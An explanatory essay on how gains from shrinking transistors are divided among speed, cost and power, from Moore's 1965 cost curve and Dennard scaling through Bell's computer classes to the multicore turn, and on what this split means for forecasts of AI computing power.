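# How the gains from smaller transistors are split between faster and cheaper chips, and what the split means for forecasts of computing power

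## What a smaller transistor gives, and the ways to use it

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. Since the 1960s chipmakers have improved their chips mainly by shrinking both. A smaller transistor switches faster, uses less electricity and takes up less silicon, which makes it cheaper. A chip designer can use those gains to make a chip that is faster, cheaper or less power-hungry, or some combination of the three, within physical limits.

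For decades, smaller transistors gave buyers gains in speed, cost and power together. Gordon Moore, who in 1965 predicted exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, later remarked that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," as quoted in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019), a survey of three decades of microprocessors. This is no longer true at the leading edge. The newest chips for artificial intelligence (AI) are far faster than those of ten years ago, but they also cost more and draw more power. The split between speed, cost and power matters for forecasts of the world's computing power, because a trend from the years when chips got cheaper may not hold once they mostly get faster.

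The usual kind of transistor, the MOSFET, has a channel that can carry current. A thin insulator separates the channel from an electrode above it, called the gate. Voltage on the gate turns the current on. Groups of transistors form circuits that do logic and arithmetic, and a processor runs those circuits in time with a clock. The slowest circuit limits how fast the clock can run.

Manufacturers build chips many at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. They print a pattern on it with light, etch it, add material, repeat this for layer after layer, and cut the disc into rectangles called dies. Flaws ruin some dies, and the share that work is the yield. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as 28 nm, N3 or N2. Node names once followed the length of the transistor gate, but they have become poor guides to what a process can do, according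 to the *Retrospective*. As a rule of thumb, Kogge (2018), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, counts a new node each time lengths shrink to about 0.7 times what they were.

Most manufacturing steps treat the whole wafer, and a finer pattern does not by itself make a step longer or use more material. The cost of a die therefore depends mainly on its area, and a circuit that fits into half the space costs roughly half as much. In practice the saving is smaller, because finer patterns need more steps and more expensive machines, which have raised the cost of each square millimeter from node to node. A shrink saves money only if the number of transistors per square millimeter rises by a larger factor than that cost.

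### Dennard's rules for a 0.7 shrink

The standard account of how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power is *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974). It addressed a known defect of short transistors. When the two ends of the channel are too close together, the voltage at one end starts to act as the gate does, and the transistor turns on too easily. The paper's remedy was to divide the voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor, and to multiply the concentration of the impurity atoms that make silicon conduct by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

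For a shrink factor of 0.7 the consequences follow one from another:

1. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide covers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the old area. Twice as many fit on the same silicon.
2. The voltage falls to 0.7, and so does the current that each transistor carries.
3. Capacitance is the charge it takes to raise a gate or a wire by one volt. It goes up with area and down with the thickness of the insulator, so it becomes 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
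4. The time a circuit needs to switch is the charge that must move (capacitance times voltage) divided by the current: 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7. The clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
5. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage: 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34, or about a third.
6. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. At the higher clock speed that is 0.34 × 1.4, or about half the old power per circuit.
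7. Half the power on half the area leaves the power per square millimeter where it was.

The last step made the rest usable, because a chip turns its power into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. Dennard and colleagues wrote that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged."

They also tested the recipe by building one set of transistors with an insulator 1,000 ångströms thick and another with an insulator 200 ångströms thick, a fivefold reduction. When they plotted current against voltage and rescaled both axes for the small device by five, the two sets of curves nearly coincided. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they could not measure the channel length precisely and because other devices showed that charge moved about ten percent less easily in the more heavily doped silicon. The voltage at which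 the transistor turns on fell by a factor of five, as they had predicted.

Shrinking a chip does not reduce wire delay or make transistors turn off more sharply, and the 1974 paper covers both problems. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a shrunken wire as it took to cross the original, and long wires limit the benefit of faster transistors. Leakage was the more serious problem. A transistor that is off still passes a little current, and how sharply this current falls below the turn-on voltage depends on temperature, not size. Each cut in the turn-on voltage therefore multiplies the leakage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, attributes the near halt in the fall of supply voltages in the early 2000s to this effect.

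*Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) repeats the 0.7 arithmetic with the voltage held constant. Area still halves and the clock still speeds up, but the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, so at the higher clock speed each circuit draws as much power as before. Putting twice as many circuits on the die then doubles the heat. The saving in silicon area therefore comes from the smaller dimensions alone, the speed comes mostly from lower capacitance, and the saving in power requires a lower voltage.

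When the voltage is also lowered, the *Retrospective* multiplies gains of 1.4 in speed, 2 in power and 2 in cost to get about 5.6 times the performance per watt per dollar for each circuit. That figure assumes that a square millimeter of silicon costs the same after the shrink. Because it combines three gains, it does not mean that the new chip is 5.6 times as fast.

### Three products from one shrink

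What the buyer gets from smaller transistors depends on the designer. William Holt, then head of manufacturing at Intel, wrote in *Moore's Law* that the falling cost of a transistor "can be allocated as cost reduction or as capability increase," depending on the product (Holt (2016) was making the economic case for further shrinks). Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, draws 100 watts and does 100 billion operations a second. Its maker moves to a process with a 0.7 shrink, the full voltage cut and no change in the cost of silicon per square millimeter. The maker could keep the old design, which now fits on half the area, and sell it for less. It could fill the old area with twice the circuits and keep the price. Or it could keep the old design and clock speed and use the gain to lower power, for a phone or a crowded data center.

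| Chip | Speed (billion operations per second) | Cost to make | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 | $100 | 100 W |
| Old design on half the area | 140 | $50 | 50 W |
| Twice the circuits on the old area | 280 | $100 | 100 W |
| Old design on half the area, at the old speed | 100 | $50 | 35 W |

Decent evidence supports the row in which the old design simply gets smaller. Borkar found that processors Intel moved unchanged to its next process reached the expected density, and that they used less power when the voltage fell along with the dimensions.

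The 280 is a best case because it assumes that the work divides neatly among twice as many circuits. If the designer instead uses the extra transistors for one larger, more complex processor, performance grows only with the square root of the area, according to a rule of thumb from Fred Pollack of Intel. Doubling the area then gives another factor of 1.4, and the chip reaches about 200. AI work divides well, since most of it consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. This is one reason AI chips have been able to use so many additional transistors.

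Power, by contrast, can fall below 35 watts. At the old clock speed the new transistors have time to spare, so the designer can lower the voltage further. Delay grows roughly in proportion as voltage falls, while energy falls with the square of the voltage. If that held exactly, the chip could run at half the original voltage and draw about 18 watts. Leakage stops real designs short of this, but designers routinely trade speed for lower power in this way. They can also combine this with extra area. Horowitz and colleagues point out that two units running at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for less power, though the second unit takes more silicon and so costs more.

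In the table, no new chip is worse than the old one in any column. Designers can no longer count on that without the voltage cut, and Kogge notes that below the 65 nm node some of them find they can have only two of lower cost, higher speed and lower power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, now sells the gain as a choice between speed and power. Its N2P process delivers 18 percent more speed than its N3E process at the same power, or 36 percent less power at the same speed. Under Dennard's rules, a single step made a circuit 40 percent faster and also halved its power. Logic circuits on N2P are 1.2 times as dense as on N3E. Shrinking lengths to 0.7 times their old size would double the density, and shrinking them from 3 to 2, as the names suggest, would more than double it.

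### Cost per transistor, and price

Whether a shrink makes transistors cheaper comes down to one identity:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × transistors per unit of area × yield)

Holt uses a shorter version, cost per area times area per transistor. Suppose a 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, costs $10,000, each square millimeter holds 100 million transistors, and 80 percent of the dies work. The wafer then yields about 5.7 trillion working transistors at roughly $1.77 per billion. Doubling the density at the same wafer price cuts this to 88 cents. If the wafer price also rises by 40 percent, the cost per transistor still falls to 0.7 of its original level, which *Moore's Law 101* from Chip History uses as its benchmark for a node.

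Smaller density gains leave less room for wafer costs to rise. When density rises by a factor of 1.2, a wafer that costs 20 percent more wipes out the saving per transistor. Analysts dispute whether density has risen faster than wafer cost since about 2011. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die at about $5.4 at N5, and higher at newer nodes.

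Large dies cost more both because they take up more area and because yield, the share of dies that work, falls as area grows. A common model, taught to engineering students in Pan's *Scaling and Economics*, sets yield equal to e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every 10 square centimeters, 90 percent of dies of 100 square millimeters work, but only 45 percent of dies of 800 square millimeters do. The large die has eight times the area and costs about sixteen times as much. Shrinking it to half its area raises the yield to 67 percent and cuts the cost of a working die to about a third, rather than half, provided that the new process has as few defects per unit of area as the old one, which new processes seldom do. Makers can recover part of the loss by switching off the faulty section of a die and selling the rest,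 so *Cost of transistors*, a set of online notes, lists tolerance of defects among the factors that determine the cost of a useful transistor.

The figures so far are costs, but buyers pay a price. Pan gives the link as price = cost ÷ (1 − m), where m is the margin, the share of the price that the seller keeps after costs. In the example above, the old chip costs $100 to make, so at a 50 percent margin it sells for $200. Suppose the shrink halves the cost to $50 and the seller, facing strong demand, raises the margin to 75 percent. The price is still $200, so the buyer saves nothing even though the transistors cost half as much to make.

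Pan's total cost also includes one-time spending on design and on masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A set of masks for a 130 nm process cost $500,000 to $1 million, or at most a dollar per chip for a maker that sells a million chips. A chip's price usually includes more than one company's profit margin, because many chip companies own no factories and buy finished wafers from a foundry such as TSMC. The wafer price in the identity then already includes the foundry's profit.

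### Speed per chip, per dollar, per watt and per square millimeter

Forecasters of computing power mostly work with trends in speed, which they measure in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with fractional parts. The simplest measure is speed per chip. Price-performance is speed per dollar of purchase price, usually adjusted for inflation. Performance per watt is speed per watt of power the chip draws, and performance density is speed per square millimeter of die.

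The same shrink can change these measures by quite different amounts. In the table, speed per chip rises by a factor of 1.4, by a factor of 2.8 or not at all, depending on how the maker used the shrink. Speed per watt rises by a factor of close to 2.8 in all three cases. Speed per dollar of manufacturing cost and speed per square millimeter both rise by a factor of 2.8 for the two faster chips and 2 for the one that stayed at the old speed. None of these figures is price-performance, which also depends on the seller's margin.

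In real chips, speed, speed per dollar and speed per watt have also grown at different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collected the specifications of Nvidia's data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed per chip, for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every 5 years and power use about every 15. Over ten years, those rates make a chip about 127 times as fast, four times as expensive and 1.6 times as power-hungry, so speed per dollar rises about 32-fold and speed per watt about 80-fold. These ratios are rough because the paper fits each trend separately, but it also finds that progress per watt outran progress per dollar. The doubling time for speed depends on the type of arithmetic. It is 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers and from about 2 to nearly 4 years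 for the 64-bit numbers that scientists use in simulations. Smaller transistors explain only part of these gains, because Nvidia also made its dies larger and added circuits specialized for AI.

The measure a forecaster needs depends on what is scarce. A forecaster who knows how much money AI companies will spend needs speed per dollar, and using speed per chip instead would overestimate the companies' computing power fourfold after a decade. If electricity is the limit, the forecaster can multiply the available power by speed per watt. If the limit is the number of wafers that foundries can process, the forecaster needs speed per square millimeter and the yield, but not the price of a chip.

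## 1965 to the early 1990s: cheaper components and new kinds of computer

In 1965 the most complex chips held a few dozen components (transistors, resistors and diodes). Gordon Moore was running research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) used cost to determine how many components a maker should put on one chip.

### Moore's cost curve

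A chip with ten components needs about the same amount of silicon and the same package as a chip with five, so each component costs about half as much. Much of the saving came from the package, which in 1965 cost far more than the silicon inside it. But yield, the share of chips that work, falls as the maker adds components, and past a certain number the defective chips cost more than the maker saves by spreading the price of the package over more components. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components.

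Moore gave no formula, but Pan's yield model gives a curve of the right shape. Suppose a maker spends $10 on every chip, however many components it has, and the process leaves an average of one fatal flaw for every 50 components. The share of n-component chips that work is then e^(−n/50). The table also shows the costs after engineers halve the flaw rate.

| Components on the chip | Cost per component, one flaw per 50 | Cost per component, one flaw per 100 |
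|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.22 | $1.11 |
| 25 | $0.66 | $0.51 |
| 50 | $0.54 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.74 | $0.27 |
| 200 | $2.73 | $0.37 |

Better manufacturing barely changes the cost of a simple chip, but it raises the number of components at which the cost per component is lowest from 50 to 100, and it halves that lowest cost. Beyond that number, the cost per component rises steeply. With the older process, a chip of 200 components costs five times as much per component as a chip of 50. In a speech thirty years later, Moore (1995) explained that because of this steep rise, the most complex chip at any time should not be much more complex than the most economical one. Counting the components on the largest chips was therefore a fair way to track the most economical design.

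Moore's count of components per chip had roughly doubled every year. The trend was a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. It started from a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen annual doublings give 65,536, the basis of his famous forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. For 1970, Moore expected the cost per component to be lowest on chips with about 1,000 components, at a tenth of the 1965 cost. Those chips would have twenty times as many components as in 1965, so each would cost about twice as much to manufacture.

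Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components on a chip could be met with components of the size already in use. At that size, 500 fitted along an inch, or 250,000 on a square inch, so 65,000 needed only about a quarter of a square inch. Makers would have to pack components closely, with little space lost to wiring, and get good yields on larger chips. Moore saw no physical barrier to higher yields, only engineering work that nobody had reason to pay for while packages cost so much more than silicon. He also noted that smaller dimensions would let a chip run faster at the same power per unit of area, nine years before Dennard and colleagues worked out the scaling rules.

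Moore also wrote that the maker of a large chip has to spread the high cost of engineering it over many identical copies or find cheaper ways to design such chips. Otherwise it might be more economical to build a large system out of smaller, separately packaged chips.

### The 1975 revision to two years

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and the chip with the most components was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three parts and considered how long each could last.

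| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Equivalent doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | about 20 | 4.3 | Continues as makers reduce defects |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5 | Continues at the same rate |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of 4 |

Shrinking supplied only about five of the sixteen doublings. The largest share came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", by which designers gave more of the surface to working components and less to wiring and the gaps that isolate components. The 1975 memory chip had so little wasted space left that few further gains of this kind were possible. Larger dies and finer lines had together produced a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the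 end of the decade.

Larger dies make components cheaper only if defects also become rarer. Moore expected this to happen because the defects had no fundamental cause, and manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as the savings justified the effort.

The often quoted doubling time of 18 months came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was estimating the growth of performance, not the number of transistors. *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (Bell, 2007) also uses it for transistors per chip after 1975. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months gives 32 times as many transistors as doubling every two years.

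### What computer makers built with cheaper components

A computer maker who believed Moore's forecast still had to decide whether to build faster computers or cheaper ones. Gordon Bell, who spent 23 years at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading maker of small computers, studied how companies chose. In *Effect of Technology on Near Term Computer Structures* (1972), Bell, Chen and Rege observed that large general-purpose computers had become faster since about 1950 while their price stayed roughly the same. Small computers had become only ten times as fast between 1960 and 1970, but their prices had dropped.

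They explained the difference by what buyers wanted. A university computing center always had more work than it could pay for, so it was "cost-limited" and took every improvement as extra speed. A factory that used a computer to control a machine needed it to be only fast enough for that job. For these "application-limited" users, makers used better technology to lower prices.

In *Computer Engineering* (1978), Bell, Mudge and McNamara turned this into a general scheme. A designer with better components can raise performance at the same price, push both performance and price to the limit of the technology, or cut the price at the same performance. They added a fourth option, a machine so different that it falls outside the usual line of development, such as the calculator.

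The first commercial mainframes, the large central computers of businesses and governments, cost $1 million or more in the early 1950s. Bell found that the price rose to about $4 million and then stayed in that range while performance kept climbing. Bell and colleagues traced how an IBM customer with a nearly constant budget moved from the 650 and 704 of the 1950s to the 370/165 of the early 1970s. They sorted such machines into bands by monthly rent, from $1,000 to more than $100,000, and noted that spending at computing centers stayed level or rose slightly.

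The reason is the cost of operating a computer, which Bell and colleagues estimated at two to four times its purchase price. Suppose a computer costs $100,000 to buy and $300,000 to operate, and the technology then improves by a factor of two. At the old price, the new machine does twice the work for the same total of $400,000, which doubles computing per dollar. At the old performance, the new machine costs $50,000 and the total falls only to $350,000, which improves computing per dollar by 14 percent. The cheaper machine gives a twofold gain only if operating costs also halve, which in Bell and colleagues' analysis happens only when it is put to a new use.

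Customers' spending on software also favored faster machines over cheaper ones. By 1978 there were about 50,000 computers in DEC's PDP-11 family. If each owner had spent one person-year on programs, at $40,000, the total would have been about $2 billion, roughly as much as the hardware had cost. Customers who had spent that much wanted a faster machine that ran their old programs, and had little reason to switch to a cheaper one that did the same work.

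A few buyers, mainly in research and national defense, wanted the most powerful computer anyone could build. For them, Seymour Cray's small team at Control Data built the CDC 6600 in the 1960s, with about 500,000 transistors. Bell judged it at least ten times as fast as any other computer then shipping. Such machines were limited by their complexity, the density of their wiring and the highest price a customer would pay, which kept rising. In 1984 the most expensive computers cost about $10 million, according to Bell (1984). In the final version of the 2007 paper, *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, Bell put the top price in 2010 at around $100 million, with only tens of machines sold. Building such machines was risky, because a design too ambitious for the available technology could produce an expensive machine that did not work.

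In 1964 a Canadian nuclear laboratory asked DEC for a device to monitor a reactor. DEC's engineers built a small general-purpose computer and programmed it for the job instead of wiring a special controller. A later version went on sale in 1965 as the PDP-8, the first minicomputer. It cost $18,000, with 4,096 words of memory and a teletype, according to DIGITAL's *PDP-8 Specifications* (1998). The small computers of the mid-1950s had sold for $60,000 to $120,000. By 1970 the PDP-8/e, which ran the same software, cost $6,500. The Computer History Museum's *DEC's Blockbuster* notes that this made it cheap enough to build into other equipment.

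That is a drop of about 18 percent a year. Prices in DEC's larger PDP-11 line fell slightly faster, from $9,300 for a PDP-11/20 in 1970 to $1,995 for a boxed LSI-11 in 1976, or about 23 percent a year. Both rates are close to the 20 percent that Bell told the US Air Force in 1977 was typical of minicomputers. These are list prices for machines that were not identical, so they show that prices were falling but give only a rough rate.

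The chips inside computers became cheaper much faster than the computers did. Over the same six years, the price of a word of PDP-11 memory fell by a factor of 7.8, against 4.7 for the boxed computer, and prices of single-chip processors were falling by up to 50 percent a year. Bell and colleagues attributed the gap to labor. Workers still had to put components on circuit boards, test them, and fit power supplies and boxes, and the cost of this work did not fall at the pace of Moore's law. A company called Computer Automation avoided part of the cost by selling its Naked Mini as a bare board, without power supply or mounting hardware. More often, the big savings came from denser chips that eliminated a whole stage of assembly.

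### New classes of computer

The microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, removed several such stages at once. Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, went into a calculator, where a program did the work that would otherwise have needed a specially designed chip. The Altair, a computer kit for hobbyists, followed in 1975, and Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack released ready-made home computers in 1977. Home computers sold in the tens of millions because individuals could afford them.

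Bell's law of computer classes generalizes from this history. About every ten years, cheaper components make possible a computer that costs much less than any before it, and that computer starts a new class with its own software, uses and manufacturers. Once the class has customers, its makers hold the price and add performance, as the mainframe makers did. Apple's Macintosh cost $2,495 in 1984 and had 128 kilobytes of memory and a black-and-white screen. In 2007, Bell noted, a portable Apple computer with a color screen and a gigabyte of memory cost $1,500. Over those 23 years the price fell by only 40 percent, while memory grew about 8,000-fold.

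New classes of computer seldom came from the companies that led the old ones. An established maker's customers gain most from a faster machine at the old price, so it has little reason to design a slower and cheaper one. IBM, for example, did not sell a conventional minicomputer until the late 1970s. Bell counted about 100 attempts to enter the minicomputer business between 1968 and 1972, but only seven survived as successful companies into the microprocessor market.

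A class of computer that keeps its price while its performance rises will eventually do the work of a more expensive class. According to Bell, machines with several microprocessors displaced minicomputers in about 1990 and mainframes in about 1995. Microprocessors caught up because the older machines used a kind of chip that improved more slowly. Buyers who needed a fixed amount of computing therefore paid much less for it, even though each maker kept its own prices steady.

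The law describes past classes of computer better than it predicts the next one. It does not specify how far prices must fall to create a new class, and Bell and colleagues thought that a new idea of what computers were for mattered more than the size of the fall. They called their account an engineer's view and invited economists to examine the figures.

### The gain in numbers before the 1990s

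Bell's prices are for whole computers. For the circuits inside them, Michael Rieger estimates in the *Retrospective* that before the early 1990s every two years brought roughly 40 percent more performance, 21 percent less power and 38 percent lower cost.

The cost figure follows from the rate of shrinking. Density doubled only about every three years, which corresponds to a shrink factor of 0.79 every two years. After a two-year shrink, a circuit covers 0.62 of its old area, so it costs 38 percent less if the price of a square millimeter of finished silicon holds steady. That price stayed nearly steady because larger wafers and better yields offset most of the cost of extra manufacturing steps. Makers also used larger dies to keep the number of transistors per chip doubling every two years. The drop in capacitance from the same shrink accounts for the power figure, because voltage stayed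 at 5 volts until about 1990. Shrinking alone would have made circuits about 27 percent faster, so the rest of the 40 percent speed gain must have come from better transistors and designs.

Compounded over ten years, these rates make a circuit about 5.4 times as fast and cut its power to less than a third and its cost to about one eleventh. Cost improved the most, and Rieger's figures don't include a further saving from those years, when chips replaced large numbers of bulky, expensive separate parts.

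## The 1990s to the 2010s: from faster clocks to more cores

Until the early 1990s, shrinking transistors lowered the cost of a circuit more than it improved speed or power use. In the late 1990s speed improved most, and clock frequencies nearly doubled every two years. They stopped rising in the mid-2000s because chips had become too hot to run much faster, and designers had to find other uses for the extra transistors that each shrink still provided.

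Michael Rieger measured these changes in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*. He used trend lines for microprocessors' pattern fineness, transistor density, clock frequency, energy per switch and scores on a standard benchmark to calculate the gain per two years over 1995 to 2000 and over 2010 to 2017. He attributed each gain to lithography (printing patterns on the wafer), transistors and materials, or circuit and processor design. All the figures are for a single circuit. A figure of 2 for power or cost means half the power or half the cost, and a figure below 1 is a loss.

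Multiplying the factors in a column gives the total gain in performance, power or cost. Multiplying the three totals gives the gain in performance per watt per dollar, which was at least 7.2-fold every two years in the first period and at least 2.4-fold in the second.

### Why the late 1990s favored speed

| Source of the gain, 1995 to 2000 | Performance | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer pitch | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
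| Extra shortening of gates | 1.15 | | |
| Lower voltage | | 2.25 | |
| Dearer silicon per square millimeter | | | 0.87 |
| Processor design | 1.23 | | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Faster clock | | 0.55 | |
| Total per two years | 2.28 | 1.99 | 1.58 to 2.26 |

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. From the mid-1990s, it shrank to 0.62 of its previous size every two years, compared with about 0.8 before. Closer circuits have shorter wires and smaller gates to charge, so with each shrink they switched 1.61 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.62), and 2.6 times as many fitted on the same area of silicon.

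Makers shortened the transistor gates faster still, to 0.54 of their previous length every two years. The current through a transistor rises with the width of its channel and falls with the length, so this raised the current by another 15 percent (0.62 ÷ 0.54). The two effects together nearly halved the time a circuit needed to switch, and clock frequencies rose 1.8-fold every two years. Designers also got more work out of each clock cycle. Scores for running a single program rose about 2.3-fold every two years, or nearly eightfold in five. Buyers got cheaper circuits as well as more speed, since the cost of a circuit fell to between 44 and 63 percent of its previous level every two years.

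Sources disagree about how much of the rise in clock speed came from faster transistors. Rieger's switching speeds account for all of it. Borkar, at Intel, found that clock frequency was doubling with each process generation, while scaling theory predicts an increase of only 43 percent. On Borkar's figures, the remaining factor of 1.4 came from elsewhere, partly from designers putting fewer gates between clock ticks. They did this by pipelining, which splits the handling of an instruction into many short stages, as on an assembly line. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and one version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Horowitz and colleagues measured the clock cycle in units of a standard gate's delay and also found that frequency grew much faster than gate speed.

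Finer pitch and lower voltage would together have cut the power of a circuit 3.6-fold every two years at a constant clock speed. Because clocks also got faster, it only halved. The number of circuits per square millimeter grew 2.6-fold every two years, so the heat per square millimeter rose by about 30 percent each time and roughly doubled between 1995 and 2000.

Under Dennard's rules, which call for cutting voltage in step with dimensions, power density would have stayed constant. Rieger's figures imply that every two years voltage fell to about 0.67 times its previous value while pitch fell to 0.62 times, and that the clock rose somewhat faster than the rules allow. Horowitz (2014) estimates a larger departure, with voltage in the 1990s falling only as the square root of feature size and frequency rising as its inverse square. Chipmakers therefore followed the rules only loosely even in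 the years that engineers remember as the age of Dennard scaling, and they used the departure to gain speed.

### Leakage and heat

Horowitz and colleagues note that chips ran at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, partly for compatibility with other equipment. From the 0.5-micrometer generation on, the supply voltage followed a rule of 10 volts per micrometer of feature size, which gives 1.3 volts at 130 nm. The voltage nearly stopped falling there, though in the fastest processors the fall had slowed one generation earlier. Rieger estimates that the energy of one switch has dropped 2,000-fold since 1990. Smaller dimensions supplied a factor of about 50, and the fall from 5 volts to just under 1 volt supplied slightly more than 25. Because this energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, another factor of 25 would need a supply of about 0.2 volts.

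Leakage limited how far chipmakers could lower the supply voltage. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the voltage at which the transistor turns on, so makers who lowered the supply voltage also had to lower the turn-on voltage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the turn-on voltage by about 160 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. For a transistor that turns on at 0.4 volts, a 0.7 shrink by Dennard's rules lowers the turn-on voltage to 0.28 volts and multiplies leakage by about 30. The next shrink multiplies it by another 11.

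Some leakage is worth accepting because the lower turn-on voltage that causes it lets the designer use a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saves energy on every switch. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total energy is smallest when leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power, but it changes by less than 10 percent anywhere between 20 and 100 percent. A 2003 article in ACM Queue put the end of useful voltage cuts at the point where leakage makes up half of a chip's total power, which is the same as 100 percent of switching power, the upper end of that range. Once chips were in this range, designers chose the turn-on voltage to balance leakage and switching power, and shrinking the transistors no longer lowered it automatically.

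Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, set a tenfold increase in transistor counts over a decade against a drop of only 30 percent in supply voltage. The effect on power is easy to work out if all ten-fold came from shrinking on a die of constant size:

1. Ten times the density means that each length fell to about 0.32 of its old value, and the capacitance of each circuit fell with it.
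2. The energy of one switch fell to 0.32 × 0.7², or about 0.155.
3. Ten times as many circuits at the old clock speed therefore draw about 1.55 times the old power.
4. If the clock also speeds up in line with the shrink, by a factor of 3.2, they draw nearly five times the old power.

With the full voltage cut, the last figure would have been 1.

By the mid-2000s there was no room for such increases. Peak power in Rieger's sample of processors reached about 100 watts per square centimeter of die at the 65 nm node, compared with about 70 watts per square centimeter for the filament of a household light bulb. Beyond 100 watts per square centimeter, it is very hard to remove heat fast enough to keep a die from overheating. Chipmakers stopped raising clock frequencies mainly for this reason, but also because signals on wires did not speed up with the transistors. Power per unit of area has since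 stayed level, with most chips well below the peak.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations side by side, started with slower clocks than CPUs and kept speeding up for longer. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,031 processors released since 2000. GPU clocks roughly tripled over the period, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. The power draw of the top GPUs doubled to about 300 watts, then leveled off in the early 2010s as it neared the limit of air and water cooling.

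Sun and colleagues also found that GPU power per square millimeter stayed within a fairly narrow band until the 7 nm node, where the first eight products ran unusually hot. They concluded that the Dennard scaling trend had generally held until then, but this overstates how much the transistors themselves contributed. Designers can also hold power per unit of area steady by switching off idle circuits and adjusting voltage and clock speed from moment to moment, as they acknowledge. Their power figures are also the makers' ratings, and a chip can stay within its rating by shutting down part of itself.

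### Pollack's rule and the turn to several cores

A shrink still gave designers about twice as many transistors in the same area. They had usually used them to build one larger, more complex processor that guessed which instructions would come next, worked on several at once and kept more data close at hand. This was an inefficient use of transistors, which Pollack described as being "on the Wrong Side of a Square Law." He compared successive Intel designs made on the same process, so that only the design differed. The 486 had 3.1 times the area of the 386, the Pentium 3.2 times that of the 486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times that of the Pentium. Each new design ran ordinary programs only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the one before.

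By Pollack's square-root rule, three times the area gives 1.73 times the performance, close to the top of that range. Rieger credits processor design with a gain of 1.23 times every two years in the late 1990s. By Pollack's rule, that gain takes 1.23², or about 1.5, times the area, so each unit of the old work could need 1.5 times as much silicon. The 0.7 at the low end of the cost column comes from this.

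When power is the limit, a large processor has a second disadvantage besides the rule, because its additional transistors also draw current. For example, the designer of a chip with one core (a complete processor that runs its own stream of instructions) might get twice as many transistors to use. This example assumes that power grows with the number of active transistors, with the clock and with the square of the voltage, and that the clock can rise in proportion to the voltage. It also assumes that the new transistors are no more efficient than the old, which leaves the shrink's other benefits out of the comparison.

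| Design | Speed at the old clock | Power at the old clock | Speed when slowed to the old power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old core | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One core of twice the area | 1.41 | 2 | 1.12 |
| Two old cores | 2 | 2 | 1.59 |

In the last column, voltage and clock are lowered together, so power falls with the cube of the voltage. Halving the power means reducing both to 0.79 of their original values, since 0.79³ is about one half. This lowers the larger core's speed from 1.41 to 1.12 and the pair's from 2 to 1.59, so doubling the transistors gives 12 percent more speed with one larger core and 59 percent more with two cores.

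A designer can also take the whole gain as lower power by running two cores at half the clock speed instead of one at full speed. The saving comes from the lower voltage that a slower clock permits, since at the same voltage two cores switching half as often use as much power as one. The two cores draw 64 percent of the single core's power if the voltage can fall to 0.8 of its old value, and 49 percent if it can fall to 0.7. As Rieger points out, the designer is using area to save power, and so gives up a cheaper chip for one that uses less power.

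The trade is worthwhile because the last bit of speed takes so much energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for a simple circuit at the 90 nm node, a small increase in speed took about 60 times as much energy at a supply of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

From about 2005, chipmakers therefore put several cores on each die. In slides on the history of processors, Hennessey (2020) dates the multicore era from 2005 to 2017 and says that designers added cores as transistors became available, while programmers had to find work that could run on all of them at once. A program written as a single sequence of steps gained nothing from a second core, whereas a faster clock had sped up every existing program without any effort by its owner.

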